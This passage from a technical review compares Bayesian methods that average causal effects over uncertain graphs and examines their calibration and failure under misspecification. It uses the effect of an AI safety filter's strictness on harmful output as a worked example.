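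In the last row, the interval no longer includes any harm, because once graph 2 has less than 2.5% of the weight, its entire peak fits into the tail that the interval leaves out.

If the prior treats equivalent graphs alike, the posterior probability spreads equally over the graphs in the true equivalence class as data accumulate (Kvisgaard and Pensar, 2025, *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data*). The weight of each possible effect then tends to the share of those graphs that imply it. In Ni's example, the chain from A to C is the only one of three equivalent graphs in which A affects C. If that effect is t, then even if the chain is the true graph, the averaged posterior converges to one third at t and two thirds at zero as the sample grows, because two of the three graphs imply no effect. Its mean converges to t/3.

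### Averaging over parent sets

The main algorithms differ in the data they accept and in what they average. All of them assume no hidden common causes and no cycles.

| Method | Data | Equations | What the program averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIDA | Continuous | Linear | One regression per parent set |
| Categorical BIDA | Categorical | Tables of probabilities | One adjusted table per adjustment set |
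| Bestie | Binary | Tables of probabilities | Interventions in sampled networks |
| Beeps, BCDAG | Continuous | Linear | Path sums in sampled models |
| Gaussian process networks | Continuous | Smooth curves | Interventions in sampled networks |
| MACE-TNP | Continuous | Any that the training simulator can produce | Nothing explicitly: a neural network outputs the average |

BIDA stands for Bayesian IDA. IDA, which Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann introduced in 2009, learns a single equivalence class of graphs and lists the effects that those graphs imply, without weighting them. Pensar and colleagues added weights in 2020.

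BIDA saves work by not treating each graph separately. Under the parent-adjustment rule, the regression depends on the graph only through the parents of X, so all graphs that give X the same parents can share a regression. If S is a parent set, and P(S | D) is the total probability of the graphs in which X has exactly those parents, then

p(τ | D) = Σ_S p(τ | S, D) · P(S | D)

With ten variables, X has 2⁹ = 512 possible parent sets, compared with 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. The algorithm takes a table of continuous data and proceeds as follows:

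1. For every variable and every possible parent set, compute the local score.
2. Combine the scores into the posterior probability of each parent set of X, using dynamic programming, which reuses partial sums so that the program never has to list the graphs.
3. For each parent set, estimate the effect by the parent-adjustment rule.
4. Mix the resulting distributions, using the probabilities from step 2 as weights.

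Step 2 takes the longest. According to Viinikka and colleagues, its running time for n variables grows in proportion to n·3ⁿ, which is about 590,000 for ten variables and 2 × 10¹³ for 25, roughly the practical limit.

Because BIDA looks only at the parents of X, it can assign a nonzero effect to a graph in which X does not affect Y. This happens in the safeguard example if the provider does not rule out arrows from Y. Under a uniform prior over all 25 graphs, the collider X → M ← Y had a posterior probability of 31%, and the six fully connected graphs shared the rest. X has no parents in the collider or in two of the fully connected graphs, so the empty parent set gets 54% of the weight. BIDA assigns all of that weight the slope from regressing Y on X alone, 0.10, even though strictness has no effect on harm in the collider. The averaged mean is 0.02, but it would be −0.01 if the collider's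 effect were set to zero.

### Categorical data, and a comparison with Bestie

Kvisgaard and Pensar extend BIDA to categorical variables and repair this drawback. A safeguard with four thresholds is a natural case, since nothing guarantees that each step from one threshold to the next has the same effect. In place of a regression, the program uses an adjusted table of frequencies:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

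Here z runs over the combinations of values of the adjustment variables. The program gives each set of probabilities a Dirichlet prior, which means adding a small number to every count. It draws 1,000 graphs with partition MCMC, finds an adjustment set in each, and mixes the resulting estimates in proportion to how often each set occurs. Sampling graphs makes larger networks feasible, but the effects are no longer computed from an exact graph posterior.

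Adjusting for many variables makes estimates from categorical data less precise because it splits the data into small cells. If strictness and risky traffic each have four levels, 400 logs leave an average of 25 in each of 16 cells. With three four-level parents instead of one, there are 256 cells, with an average of fewer than two logs in each. Kvisgaard and Pensar therefore prefer the "minimal parent set," which leaves out parents that aren't needed to remove confounding. To find it, the program must check whether a directed path leads from X to Y, and if there is none, it sets the effect to zero.

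In Child, a benchmark network with 20 variables, the first variable has no effect on the second in 78% of ordered pairs. With samples of 300, the version with full parent sets put 5% of the weight on zero effects, while the version with minimal parent sets put 84% there and gave more accurate estimates. Full parent sets are in principle more robust when a sampled graph has the right parents of X but a reversed arrow further on hides the path to Y. In the simulations, this advantage rarely outweighed the accuracy gained by assigning zero effects.

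The method summarises an effect with many categories using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the distributions of the outcome under the different settings lie from their average. It is zero if the setting makes no difference. Because the divergence has no sign, a provider could use it to learn that strictness matters, but not whether it helps. To learn that, the provider would have to look at the estimated intervention probabilities, which the method also produces.

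Bestie is an R package for binary data that implements a method Moffa and colleagues published in 2017. It fills in all the probability tables of each sampled graph and computes the intervention's effect in the complete network. Kvisgaard and Pensar gave BIDA and Bestie the same sampled graphs, so that the methods differed only in how they computed the effects. The data came from 30 random networks with 10 variables and 30 with 20 variables, with 300, 1,000 or 3,000 observations.

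BIDA with minimal parent sets had about the same mean squared error as Bestie, but with full parent sets it was less accurate, especially in small samples. BIDA computed the effects much faster, taking 3 seconds for 20 variables and 300 observations, compared with 107 seconds for Bestie, after about 14 seconds of graph sampling for each method. A third method, by Castelletti and colleagues, took six to nine hours for ten variables, partly because its software handles one outcome at a time and had to run ten times.

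On nine benchmark networks with 8 to 76 variables, BIDA was usually more accurate than two versions of IDA, but slower. On the largest network, with 1,000 observations, BIDA took about 17 minutes and IDA took less than 30 seconds. BIDA did poorly on two of the nine networks, Sachs and Water2, where the sampler visited very few graphs and probably missed much of the posterior. This failure would be easy to overlook in practice. If the sampler stays at one graph, the program records no variance between graphs, so the result is still labeled an average but its uncertainty looks as small as if one graph had been selected.

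All of these data came from simulated categorical networks without hidden variables, as the method assumes. The comparisons therefore measure how well BIDA computes the average when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would do with a provider's logs. Kvisgaard and Pensar recommend the method for choosing which effects to test by experiment, and call its causal assumptions strong and untestable.

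### Sampling complete linear models

Beeps, which Viinikka and colleagues introduced together with their graph sampler Gadget, uses the whole graph instead of just the parents of X. It takes continuous data and assumes a linear-Gaussian model. The steps are:

1. Draw a graph from the posterior.
2. Given the graph, draw the coefficients of each equation from their posterior, a t-distribution with a known formula.
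3. Put the coefficients into a matrix B, in which row i, column j holds the coefficient on the arrow from j to i, and compute A = (I − B)⁻¹.
4. Record A, which contains the total effect of every variable on every other, and start again.

Step 3 is path tracing in matrix form. The inverse equals I + B + B² + …, where the entries of B² are products of coefficients along two-arrow paths, those of B³ are products along three-arrow paths, and so on. The series ends because every path in a graph without cycles is finite. With the estimated coefficients, the series reproduces the safeguard's two total effects, −0.31 and 0.10. Where no path exists, as in the collider, the entry of A is exactly zero.

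Beeps can also estimate the effect of several interventions at once. It sets the coefficients on all arrows into the intervened variables to zero before it inverts the matrix. If the provider could fix the share of risky requests as well as the strictness, for example by sending the excess to another system, the arrow between X and M would no longer matter. Raising strictness by one standard deviation would then change harm by −0.31 under either graph. The between-graph variance would disappear, but the provider would be estimating the effect of a different policy.

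Viinikka and colleagues compared Beeps with BIDA on 50 simulated linear-Gaussian networks, with 200 observations from each. Beeps had the lower mean squared error, even though it relied on sampled graphs while BIDA computed the probabilities of its parent sets exactly. Beeps also outperformed the IDA-based methods for joint interventions. They then drew 50 datasets of 100 to 1,600 observations from a linear-Gaussian model of the expression of 107 plant genes, and the gain in accuracy was greatest in the smaller datasets. Beeps requires a lot of computing time. They ran the samplers for one hour with 20 variables, three hours with 50 and twelve hours with the gene network. The simulated data in both tests satisfied the method's assumptions.

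Another program for linear-Gaussian data samples the graph and its coefficients together in one random walk. Castelletti and Mascaro (2022), in *BCDAG*, describe this R package, which builds on earlier work by Castelletti and Consonni. The user supplies the data, a prior probability for each connection and the number of steps. At each step the program:

1. takes one step of structure MCMC, which keeps or changes the current graph;
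2. draws new coefficients and noise variances for the current graph;
3. stores the graph and its parameters, from which it can later compute any effect.

The program discards the early steps and averages the effects from the remaining ones to get the estimate. Counting each graph's neighbours for the acceptance rule is slow in large networks, so a faster setting treats the old and new graphs as having the same number of neighbours. In a simulation with 10, 20 and 40 variables, Castelletti and Mascaro found that this approximation improved as the number of variables grew.

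By default, the package returns every sampled effect, but its BMA option returns only their mean. For the safeguard, the mean is roughly −0.11 and would hide both peaks, so the default output is preferable.

As with any use of structure MCMC, the walk can get stuck. The package provides diagnostic plots of the number of arrows and the running probability of each arrow. Stable plots are reassuring, but the walk may still have missed a separate peak. Castelletti and Mascaro demonstrate the package on 200 observations simulated from a random linear-Gaussian model with eight variables, discarding the first 1,000 steps and keeping the next 5,000. The example shows how to use the software but does not compare its accuracy with that of other methods.

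### Gaussian process networks

In all the linear methods, one more unit of strictness has the same effect at every level. Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa drop this assumption by giving each variable an equation of the form

V = f(parents of V) + normal noise

where f is an unknown smooth curve. Their prior for f is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. The effect of an intervention is then a curve too, the expected value of Y at each level x, and the change from x to x + 1 can differ from one level to another.

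To estimate this curve from continuous data, Giudice and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a graph from an approximate posterior, together with a weight that corrects for the approximation.
2. For each equation, draw settings such as how quickly the curve may bend and how large the noise is.
3. Set X to x and go through the other variables in causal order, drawing the value of each from its curve given the values of its parents.
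4. Record the expected value of Y, repeat for other levels of x and other graphs, and take the weighted average.

This takes a lot of computation because each new combination of a variable and its parents needs its own curve, whose settings the program must also sample. A local version that takes less computation fits one regression of Y on X and the parents of X, as BIDA does, but uses a separate curve for each predictor.

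To check both versions, Giudice and colleagues simulated 100 observations of four variables, few enough variables that they could enumerate every possible graph and estimate the true posterior directly. The full method came steadily closer to that posterior as it sampled more graphs. The local version ran about 3.5 times faster, but a gap remained between its distribution and the true posterior, and its distribution was too narrow. Its regression has to capture in one step an effect that may pass through a chain of curved relationships, and a sum of separate curves often cannot do that.

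With 50 observations of five variables, the true intervention curves stayed roughly within the full method's 80% intervals. These intervals were considerably wider when the graph was unknown. On the same data, averaging over linear-Gaussian graphs gave strongly biased estimates with narrow intervals wherever the true effect was curved. Averaging did not help because every model was linear, and the between-graph variance reflects only disagreement among the candidates, not errors they all share.

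The simulated curves were sums of straight lines and waves, so they did not come from the Gaussian process prior. The data otherwise followed the model, with separate contributions from each parent, normal noise and no hidden variables. Giudice and colleagues also analysed 118 measurements of 13 plant genes, using 800 sampled graphs. Their estimates of one gene's effect on another ranged from positive to zero depending on the first gene's level, while the linear model gave a sharply peaked estimate of a single slope. The data included no interventions on the genes, so the comparison cannot show which answer is closer to the truth.

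### Training a neural network to do the averaging

Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, take a different route. Their neural network, MACE-TNP, receives a table of observations and a question of the form "what happens to Y if somebody sets X to x?", and outputs a probability distribution for Y. At no point does it list or sample graphs. It learns from simulated examples, which a program creates like this:

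1. Draw a graph and a set of equations from a prior.
2. Simulate a table of observations from them.
3. Pick a variable, set it to various values in the same equations, and simulate the outcomes.
4. Show the network the observations and the intervention, but not the graph, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the simulated outcomes.

This produces an average over graphs because different graphs can generate the same observations. Suppose that, among all simulated tables resembling the provider's logs, half come from graph 1 and half from graph 2. A network that isn't given the graph scores best by predicting an equal mixture of the two sets of outcomes. With unlimited examples and a large enough network, the best possible prediction is exactly the averaged interventional distribution.

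Dhir and colleagues tested this on two variables with linear equations and normal noise, where the exact answer is available. The distance between the network's output and the exact averaged distribution shrank towards zero as observations increased. When the data could not determine the direction of the arrow, the output correctly did not converge to the distribution under the true graph. Five observations from a real intervention brought it closer to that distribution.

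They then used three variables to test whether the network could tell a confounder from a mediator, as the provider must. It approached the right answer in both cases, but the noise variances in the training and test data made the causal direction identifiable. When they hid the confounder from the network, the error levelled off above zero.

For more complicated equations, each method's score is the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the simulated outcomes, so lower is better. The table shows means and standard errors over 100 datasets. DECI averages over graphs but uses a single best fit for the equations, and NoGAM selects one graph.

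| Test data | MACE-TNP | Gaussian process networks | DECI | NoGAM, one graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, Gaussian process curves | 563.9 ± 23.4 | 628.5 ± 27.5 | 632.0 ± 25.6 | 749.4 ± 43.0 |
| 3 variables, neural network equations | 527.9 ± 19.8 | 706.8 ± 5.0 | 588.0 ± 23.6 | 815.6 ± 58.4 |
| 20 variables, mixed | 660.4 ± 5.2 | Too slow to run | 686.3 ± 6.7 | 942.7 ± 23.8 |
| 40 variables, mixed | 665.8 ± 4.8 | Too slow to run | 683.0 ± 5.1 | 986.0 ± 20.0 |

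MACE-TNP had the best score in every row, and NoGAM, which selects one graph, had the worst. NoGAM also uses a different algorithm to find its graph, so the gap does not isolate the benefit of averaging.

In the two rows with three variables, MACE-TNP was trained on the same kind of equations it was tested on. When Dhir and colleagues trained it on neural network equations and tested it on Gaussian process curves, its score worsened from 563.9 to 678.0, which was worse than all four of the other methods that average over graphs. When they trained it on Gaussian process curves and tested it on neural network equations, its score worsened from 527.9 to 608.3, which was worse than DECI's. Training on both kinds restored most of the accuracy, with scores of 583.9 on Gaussian process curves and 531.0 on neural network equations. The simulator is in effect the prior, so a provider that is sure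 no arrow leaves Y would have to simulate new examples with that constraint and retrain the network.

Training takes most of the computation and requires a lot of simulated data. After that, each new question takes a single pass through the network. The computation in that pass grows with the square of the number of variables and the square of the number of observations.

MACE-TNP's output is limited for judging a safety intervention because it predicts the outcome of a single case, which mixes uncertainty about the graph with ordinary variation between cases. In the safeguard example, harmful output varies between deployments with a standard deviation of about 1 under either graph. When strictness is set one standard deviation above average, the two graphs' predictions differ by only 0.41, so their mixture has a single broad peak. The provider could read off the averaged mean of −0.11 but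 would not see that it comes from two conflicting effects. BIDA, Beeps and BCDAG separate uncertainty about the graph from variation between cases because they return the posterior of the effect itself.

Dhir and colleagues also applied MACE-TNP, without retraining it, to real measurements of 11 proteins in thousands of cells. Unlike the plant gene data, these measurements include experiments in which researchers intervened on five of the proteins. MACE-TNP scored 998.9 and DECI 1,000.9, with standard errors above 100, so MACE-TNP had almost none of the lead it had on simulated data.

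## Whether averaging is better calibrated than choosing one graph

For the safeguard, averaging over graph 1 and graph 2 gives a standard deviation about four times as large as choosing either graph. The larger standard deviation is useful only if it matches how far off the estimates are. There are several ways to check this, and a method can pass one and fail another.

### Edges, intervals and errors

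*Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing Calibration* (Jabbari, Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper, 2017) defines probabilities as well calibrated if events predicted with probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. For edges, this means that when a method gives each of many arrows a probability of 80%, about 80% of them exist. For effects, it means that 95% intervals contain the true effect in 95% of problems. Calibration is separate from error, which is usually measured as the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect and doesn't depend on the stated uncertainty.

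Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A program that reported the whole number line 95 times out of 100 and an arbitrary point the other five times would have perfectly calibrated 95% intervals, but they would be useless.

Calibrated edge probabilities do not guarantee calibrated effect intervals either, because an interval also depends on the distribution of the effect within each graph. In *Interventional Processes For Causal Uncertainty Quantification*, Dance, Orbanz and Gretton (2026) take the graph as known but still add a step to correct the coverage of their posterior intervals, because their likelihood is a convenient approximation. Conversely, a badly calibrated edge probability can be harmless. If strictness affects a fourth variable that affects nothing else, a wrong probability for that edge does not change the estimated effect of strictness on harmful output.

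### What the premises guarantee

The case for averaging rests on three premises:

1. The true graph and its equations are among the candidates.
2. The prior matches how truths arise. If graph 1 has a prior probability of 70%, it is the true graph in 70% of the situations the prior describes, and the same goes for the coefficients.
3. The program computes the posterior correctly.

Imagine a long series of problems in which the graph and coefficients come from the prior and the data come from the resulting model. Pick out all the problems that produced the same dataset D. Given the premises, the true effects behind them follow the posterior distribution for D. A 95% interval holds 95% of that distribution, so it contains the truth in 95% of these problems. This is true of every dataset, and therefore of the whole series:

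P(τ in interval) = E[P(τ in interval | D)] = 0.95

The same argument shows that edge probabilities are calibrated. The argument does not hold for graph selection, which uses the posterior from a single graph instead of the full posterior. If graph 1 has a weight of 70%, selection gives the interval from −0.41 to −0.21. This interval contains the truth 95% of the time when graph 1 is true and almost never when graph 2 is true, so its coverage is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%.

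However, the guarantee is an average over the prior. Suppose the provider gives graph 1 a weight of 98%, so that the averaged interval runs from −0.41 to −0.18. In situations where graph 1 is true, such intervals contain the effect 96.9% of the time, and where graph 2 is true they never do. The average is 95%, as promised. But a provider whose operators and users in fact behave as in graph 2 has an interval that misses. (Covering a fixed truth is the aim of the unions of intervals that Ni describes.)

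The problem is milder when the weights are more even. When one graph has 70% of the weight, the averaged interval covers the effect 96.4% of the time under graph 1 and 91.7% of the time under graph 2.

### When selection has the smaller error

Let μ be the averaged mean. For any estimate a, the expected squared error given the data is

E[(τ − a)² | D] = Var(τ | D) + (a − μ)²

The averaged estimate is μ, so the second term is zero and no other estimate has a lower expected squared error. Selection uses the effect under the leading graph. If the other graph has weight p and the two effects differ by Δ, this estimate is pΔ away from μ, which adds p²Δ² to the expected squared error.

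For the safeguard, Δ is 0.4125. The next table gives the root mean squared error and the coverage of the interval obtained by selecting one graph. If the weights are correct, the averaged interval has 95% coverage in every row.

| Weight of graph 1 | Error of averaging | Error of selection | Coverage of selection's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 48% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 67% |
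| 90% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 93% |

Averaging's advantage in accuracy fades faster than its advantage in coverage. At 90%, the two estimates are almost equally accurate, but the interval from choosing one graph still misses the true effect about three times as often as it should.

Now suppose that the weights are wrong. The leading graph has weight w but is the true one with frequency q. Uncertainty within each graph adds the same amount to both errors, so it can be left out. Selection is then exactly right with frequency q and otherwise off by Δ:

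Selection: (1 − q)Δ²

Averaging: [q(1 − w)² + (1 − q)w²]Δ²

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from averaging:

Gain = (1 − w)(1 + w − 2q)Δ²

Selection does better only if this is negative, which requires q > (1 + w)/2. A graph with a weight of 60% would have to be right more than 80% of the time, so selection does better when the weights are far too cautious. For example, a provider that gives two graphs equal weight because the logs cannot distinguish them will do worse than an engineer who knows the product well enough to pick the right one more than 75% of the time. Adding the engineer's knowledge to the prior, where it belongs, would restore the advantage of averaging.

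Overconfident weights reduce the gain from averaging but don't reverse it. If the leading graph is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.16Δ² with the correct weight of 60%, 0.07Δ² with a weight of 90%, and 0.016Δ² with a weight of 98%. At a weight of 100%, averaging is the same as selecting that graph, so the gain is zero.

Coverage falls more abruptly. With the same 60% frequency and a weight of 90%, the averaged interval for the safeguard still contains the truth 88% of the time, because it reaches into the smaller peak. With a weight of 98%, the interval no longer reaches that peak, and its coverage drops to 58%, compared with 57% for selection. An overconfident average is hardly worse than selection, but it offers almost none of the protection that averaging is meant to provide.

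### Averaging as a guide to decisions

Kaptein compares choosing one graph with averaging over graphs by the losses from acting on each. There are two variables, and either X causes Y or Y causes X. Someone who chooses one graph takes the best action under the more probable graph. Someone who averages takes the action with the lowest expected loss, weighting the loss under each graph by that graph's probability.

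Averaging and selection can lead to different decisions even when the choice is yes or no. Suppose the provider must decide whether to tighten the safeguard and wants to minimise expected harm. Tightening lowers harm by 0.31 under graph 1 and raises it by 0.10 under graph 2. A provider who averages would therefore tighten whenever graph 1 has a weight above 24%, while one who selects the more probable graph would tighten only above 50%. Between these weights, the provider who averages tightens even though graph 2 is more probable, because the reduction in harm under graph 1 is larger than the increase under graph 2.

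Kaptein proves that averaging minimises expected loss given the data, assuming that the truth comes from the analyst's prior. A second theorem extends this to what Kaptein calls the frequentist risk. That term normally means the expected loss for one fixed truth, but Kaptein also averages over graphs and coefficients drawn from the prior. Like the first theorem, the second therefore guarantees only average performance when the truth comes from the prior, not performance in a particular deployment.

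Kaptein also states a lower bound on the benefit of averaging that is positive whenever the best action differs between graphs, the loss is sensitive enough to the action, and selection sometimes picks the wrong graph. This cannot hold in general. If graph 1 has a weight of 70%, both approaches lead to tightening the safeguard, so the benefit is zero even though the opposite action is best under graph 2.

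Kaptein describes a loss with a hard threshold as a case where averaging fails. The loss is zero if the action changes the outcome by more than a set amount in either direction, and large otherwise. If two equally probable graphs imply effects with opposite signs, averaging may choose an action near zero and incur the large loss under both.

But an action near zero has the highest possible expected loss here, so minimising expected loss would never lead to it. A large action would clear the threshold under either graph. The example is evidence against a different procedure, which finds the best action under each graph and averages those actions. The loss is also discontinuous, so Kaptein's theorems do not cover it. If the strictest setting is best under one graph and the laxest is best under the other, averaging over graphs does not imply a setting in the middle. The provider should compute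 the expected loss of each available setting and compare them.

Kaptein's simulations tested averaging with a quadratic loss, for which the two procedures coincide. Each run picked the causal direction at random, with equal probability. The data had either a curved relationship or noise whose spread depended on the cause, either of which can reveal the direction. The simulations varied the number of observations (10, 50, 100 or 500), the size of the effect (small or large) and the cost of acting (low or high).

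Two discovery methods estimated the probability of each direction. One fitted smooth curves in both directions and checked which residuals were less dependent on the predictor. The other fitted quadratic curves and combined their fit with a similar check. Each method ran on 100 resampled versions of the dataset, and the probability of a direction was the share of versions that favoured it. There were 100 runs for each combination of settings, or 6,400 in total.

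| Runs | Smooth curves | Quadratic regression |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Large effect | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small effect | 0.137 | 0.023 |
| Low cost of acting | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| High cost of acting | 0.103 | 0.041 |

Each entry is the mean reduction in loss from averaging over graphs instead of selecting one, and the overall mean was 0.103. The benefit shrank by roughly 0.05 as the sample grew from 10 to 500 observations, because the estimated probabilities moved towards 0 or 1. It would persist for the safeguard, because the logs cannot show which of the two graphs is correct.

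The size of these reductions is hard to interpret because the paper's scoring formula counts the cost of acting twice. It penalises distance from a best action that Kaptein has already scaled down to allow for the cost, then adds the cost again. This favours small actions, and averaging always shrinks the action towards zero. For example, with a true slope of 2 and the high cost, selecting the correct graph gives a loss of 0.46, while averaging with only 60% of the weight on that graph gives a lower loss of 0.21. The distortion is much weaker at the low cost, where the reported benefits were larger, so it probably does not explain the whole result.

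Kaptein acknowledges that the probabilities in these simulations were shares of resampled datasets, not true posterior probabilities. The study also measured only losses, so it did not test whether the intervals were calibrated.

### What calibration tests have found

In *Semiparametric Bayesian structure learning of nonparanormal directed acyclic graphs with local–global shrinkage*, Nazari and Arashi (2026) tested coverage directly. They simulated 300 observations of 20 variables in a chain and used four methods to compute nominal 95% intervals for the total effect of the first variable on the last. Three of the methods assume normal data and differ in their priors for the coefficients and noise. One of these, CPNIG, is the model behind the BCDAG package. The fourth, Nazari and Arashi's own, uses only the rank order of the values and assumes that each variable is an increasing function of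 a hidden normal variable. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true effect.

| Method | Normal data | Heavy tails | Skewed | Skewed with heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPNIG | 92.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 49.5% |
| WIG | 92.0% | 67.5% | 76.0% | 53.0% |
| nCPNG | 93.0% | 71.5% | 80.5% | 56.5% |
| Rank-based | 94.5% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.0% |

All four methods average over graphs sampled from a posterior, but this did not protect the first three from a wrong assumption about the data. In the worst case, a stated probability of 95% was really about 50%. Rates of harmful output are likely to be skewed, with many deployments near zero and a few far above, so a provider's results will probably be closer to the right-hand column than the left.

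The table has no row for graph selection, so it cannot show whether averaging covered the true effect more often than selection would have. In the theory, the true effect is on the scale of the hidden normal variables, and methods that work on the raw scale may miss it partly because they estimate a different number. However, a provider wants the effect on the raw scale, in harmful responses per thousand.

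Nazari and Arashi's guarantee of coverage also assumes that the analyst knows the causal order of the variables up to Markov equivalence, and it applies only after the method has found the right graph, so it doesn't help to decide between graph 1 and graph 2. A smaller oddity is that two of the rank-based results are 93.8% and 94.2%, although the paper gives 200 simulated datasets per row, which allows only multiples of 0.5%.

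*Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (Nazari, Arashi and Sadeghkhani, 2026) tested edge probabilities on 12 simulated random graphs with 25 variables each, sorting all 7,200 possible arrows by the probability its sampler assigned.

| Assigned probability | Possible arrows | Mean probability | Share that existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 7,046 | 0.00 | 1.8% |
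| 20–40% | 30 | 0.28 | 6.7% |
| 40–60% | 11 | 0.46 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 4 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Over 80% | 109 | 0.99 | 93.6% |

Nazari and colleagues describe the calibration as good at the extremes and warn against trusting the middle. The middle rows contain too few arrows to show much, since 6.7% of 30 is two arrows. The arrows in the bottom row were wrong about 6% of the time, although the method implied 1%.

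In the first row, the 1.8% of possible arrows that existed amount to about 127 arrows, while all the other rows together contain about 109 true arrows. More than half of the true arrows therefore had an assigned probability of 20% or less, and the average assigned probability in that group was close to zero. This is a serious error for estimating effects, because if the sampler almost never includes an arrow on the only path from X to Y, the averaged posterior puts nearly all its weight on an effect of exactly zero.

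The data in this test were linear and normal, as the method assumes, so the third premise probably failed. The sampler changes one arrow at a time, and Nazari and colleagues report that it moves too slowly. With 40 or more variables, 6,000 steps gave an effective sample size of about zero for the arrows they tracked.

Their score also treats Markov equivalent graphs unequally, which is the problem Ni warns about. In each of 174 equivalence classes of four-variable graphs, one member scored strictly higher than the rest, and the median gap between the best and worst members was a factor of more than 4,000. A gap that large between the provider's two graphs would shift their probabilities from 50–50 to more than 99.9% for one of them, and the averaged interval would then be as narrow as the one from selecting a single graph.

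*Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under Model Misspecification* (2025) tests whole graphs instead of single arrows. Its method reports a set of graphs around its best estimate that holds at least 95% of the posterior probability. In ten simulated datasets, each with 500 observations on ten variables, this set contained the true graph's equivalence class, to the extent the data could identify it, six times. Even with only ten datasets, a set with 95% coverage would succeed six times or fewer in only about one in a thousand such experiments. However, all ten datasets came from one true graph, and Bayesian calibration guarantees the right coverage only on average over many graphs.

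If edge probabilities are poorly calibrated, an analyst can try to correct them afterwards. Jabbari and colleagues did this in simulated networks of 1,000 and 2,000 variables, some of them hidden. Using between 70 and 210 pairs of variables whose true relationship was known, they trained a small neural network to map the stated probabilities to the observed frequencies. The neural network improved the calibration of the probabilities for all the remaining pairs.

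A provider with three variables has no such set of known arrows, though it could build one from past deployments where someone tested the effects experimentally. Even then, the correction applies to one pair of variables at a time. An effect depends on which arrows occur together, and separate probabilities for each pair do not determine how likely each combination is.

### When no candidate graph is right

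The first premise is the hardest to defend for deployment logs. The posterior only compares the candidate graphs with one another, so if all of them are wrong, it tends to concentrate on whichever fits least badly. Suppose one wrong graph fits slightly better than the others, with a log-likelihood that is higher by an average of 0.01 per deployment. The likelihood ratio in its favour is about 55 to one after 400 deployments and more than 10¹⁷ to one after 4,000. The variance between graphs disappears, and the averaged interval narrows around that graph's estimate of the effect, which can have the wrong sign.

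A hidden common cause can produce exactly this. Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, consider two variables with no arrow between them and an unmeasured cause that affects both. They calculate when a standard linear-Gaussian score will prefer a graph with a false arrow between the two. With N observations, a large-sample approximation gives the condition

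N · log(1 / (1 − ρ²)) > log N

where ρ is the correlation that remains between the two variables once the parents of one of them are held fixed. The critical value is close to √(log N / N), which is 0.12 for 400 deployments and 0.016 for 40,000. More data thus make the mistake easier, because even a faint trace of the hidden cause becomes statistically clear and the candidate graphs have only an arrow with which to explain it.

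In the safeguard example, ρ is −0.29, and its magnitude is well above the critical value. Suppose that the safeguard does nothing, and that operators with skilled engineers choose strict settings and also have less harmful output for other reasons. If risky traffic leads to strict settings, the odds calculated from the logs would still be 1.8 million to one in favour of an arrow from strictness to harm. The estimate under Graph 1 would show a large benefit from a useless safeguard. With weights of one half, the averaged interval from −0.40 to 0.18 would contain the true value of zero, but only because it spans two wrong estimates, one on each side of zero.

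Ghosh and colleagues show that a hidden cause can make the posterior either less or more certain. Data can normally identify a true collider, X₁ → X₂ ← X₃. If a hidden cause links X₁ and X₃, a false arrow joins them, so every pair is connected and the posterior spreads over six equivalent graphs. But if a fourth variable has an arrow into X₁, the false arrow from X₃ to X₁ creates a new collider there, and this graph has no equivalents. Nearly all the posterior probability can then go to a single graph containing a false arrow, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that hidden causes are absent.

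When all the candidate models are wrong, the posterior may not even find the best one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with a main example in which a coin toss determines how each observation is generated. On heads, X is a random number between −1 and 1 and Y is pure noise. On tails, both are exactly zero. The candidate models are polynomials of increasing degree, all with noise of constant spread. The best candidate is a flat line, which gives the right average of Y everywhere. But as data accumulated, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly, which limited how well averaging over the models could do.

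The problem arose because the data mixed noisy and noiseless points, which no candidate model allowed for. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the spread constant, ordinary Bayesian averaging worked very well. Deployment logs could resemble the mixed data if many small deployments had no risky traffic and no harmful output. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open whether this happens in real data.

### Repairs and whether they reach causal effects

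Grünwald and van Ommen propose to trust the data less. They raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior

Ordinary Bayesian inference has η = 1, and with η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. The SafeBayes method sets η by checking how well the posterior after each observation predicts the next one. In one version of the coin example, it set η to about 0.4, and the predictions became very good.

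With a learning rate of 0.4, the safeguard would reduce the odds in favour of a strictness-to-harm arrow from 1.8 million:1 to less than 100:1. This is a sensible precaution if the model may be wrong, but it has no bearing on the choice between graph 1 and graph 2, because their likelihoods are equal and stay equal when raised to the same power.

Stacking replaces the posterior weights altogether. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call Bayesian model averaging flawed when the true process is not among the candidates. They fit each model with one observation left out, record the probability density it gives to that observation, and repeat this for all observations (in practice with a fast approximation). They then choose the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which must be non-negative and add up to one, to maximise

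Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | all other data, model k)

Stacking uses cross-validation to choose the weights that give the best combined predictions, so two mediocre models can both receive weight if they make different mistakes. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for using cross-validation this way to generate predictions when none of the candidate models is true.

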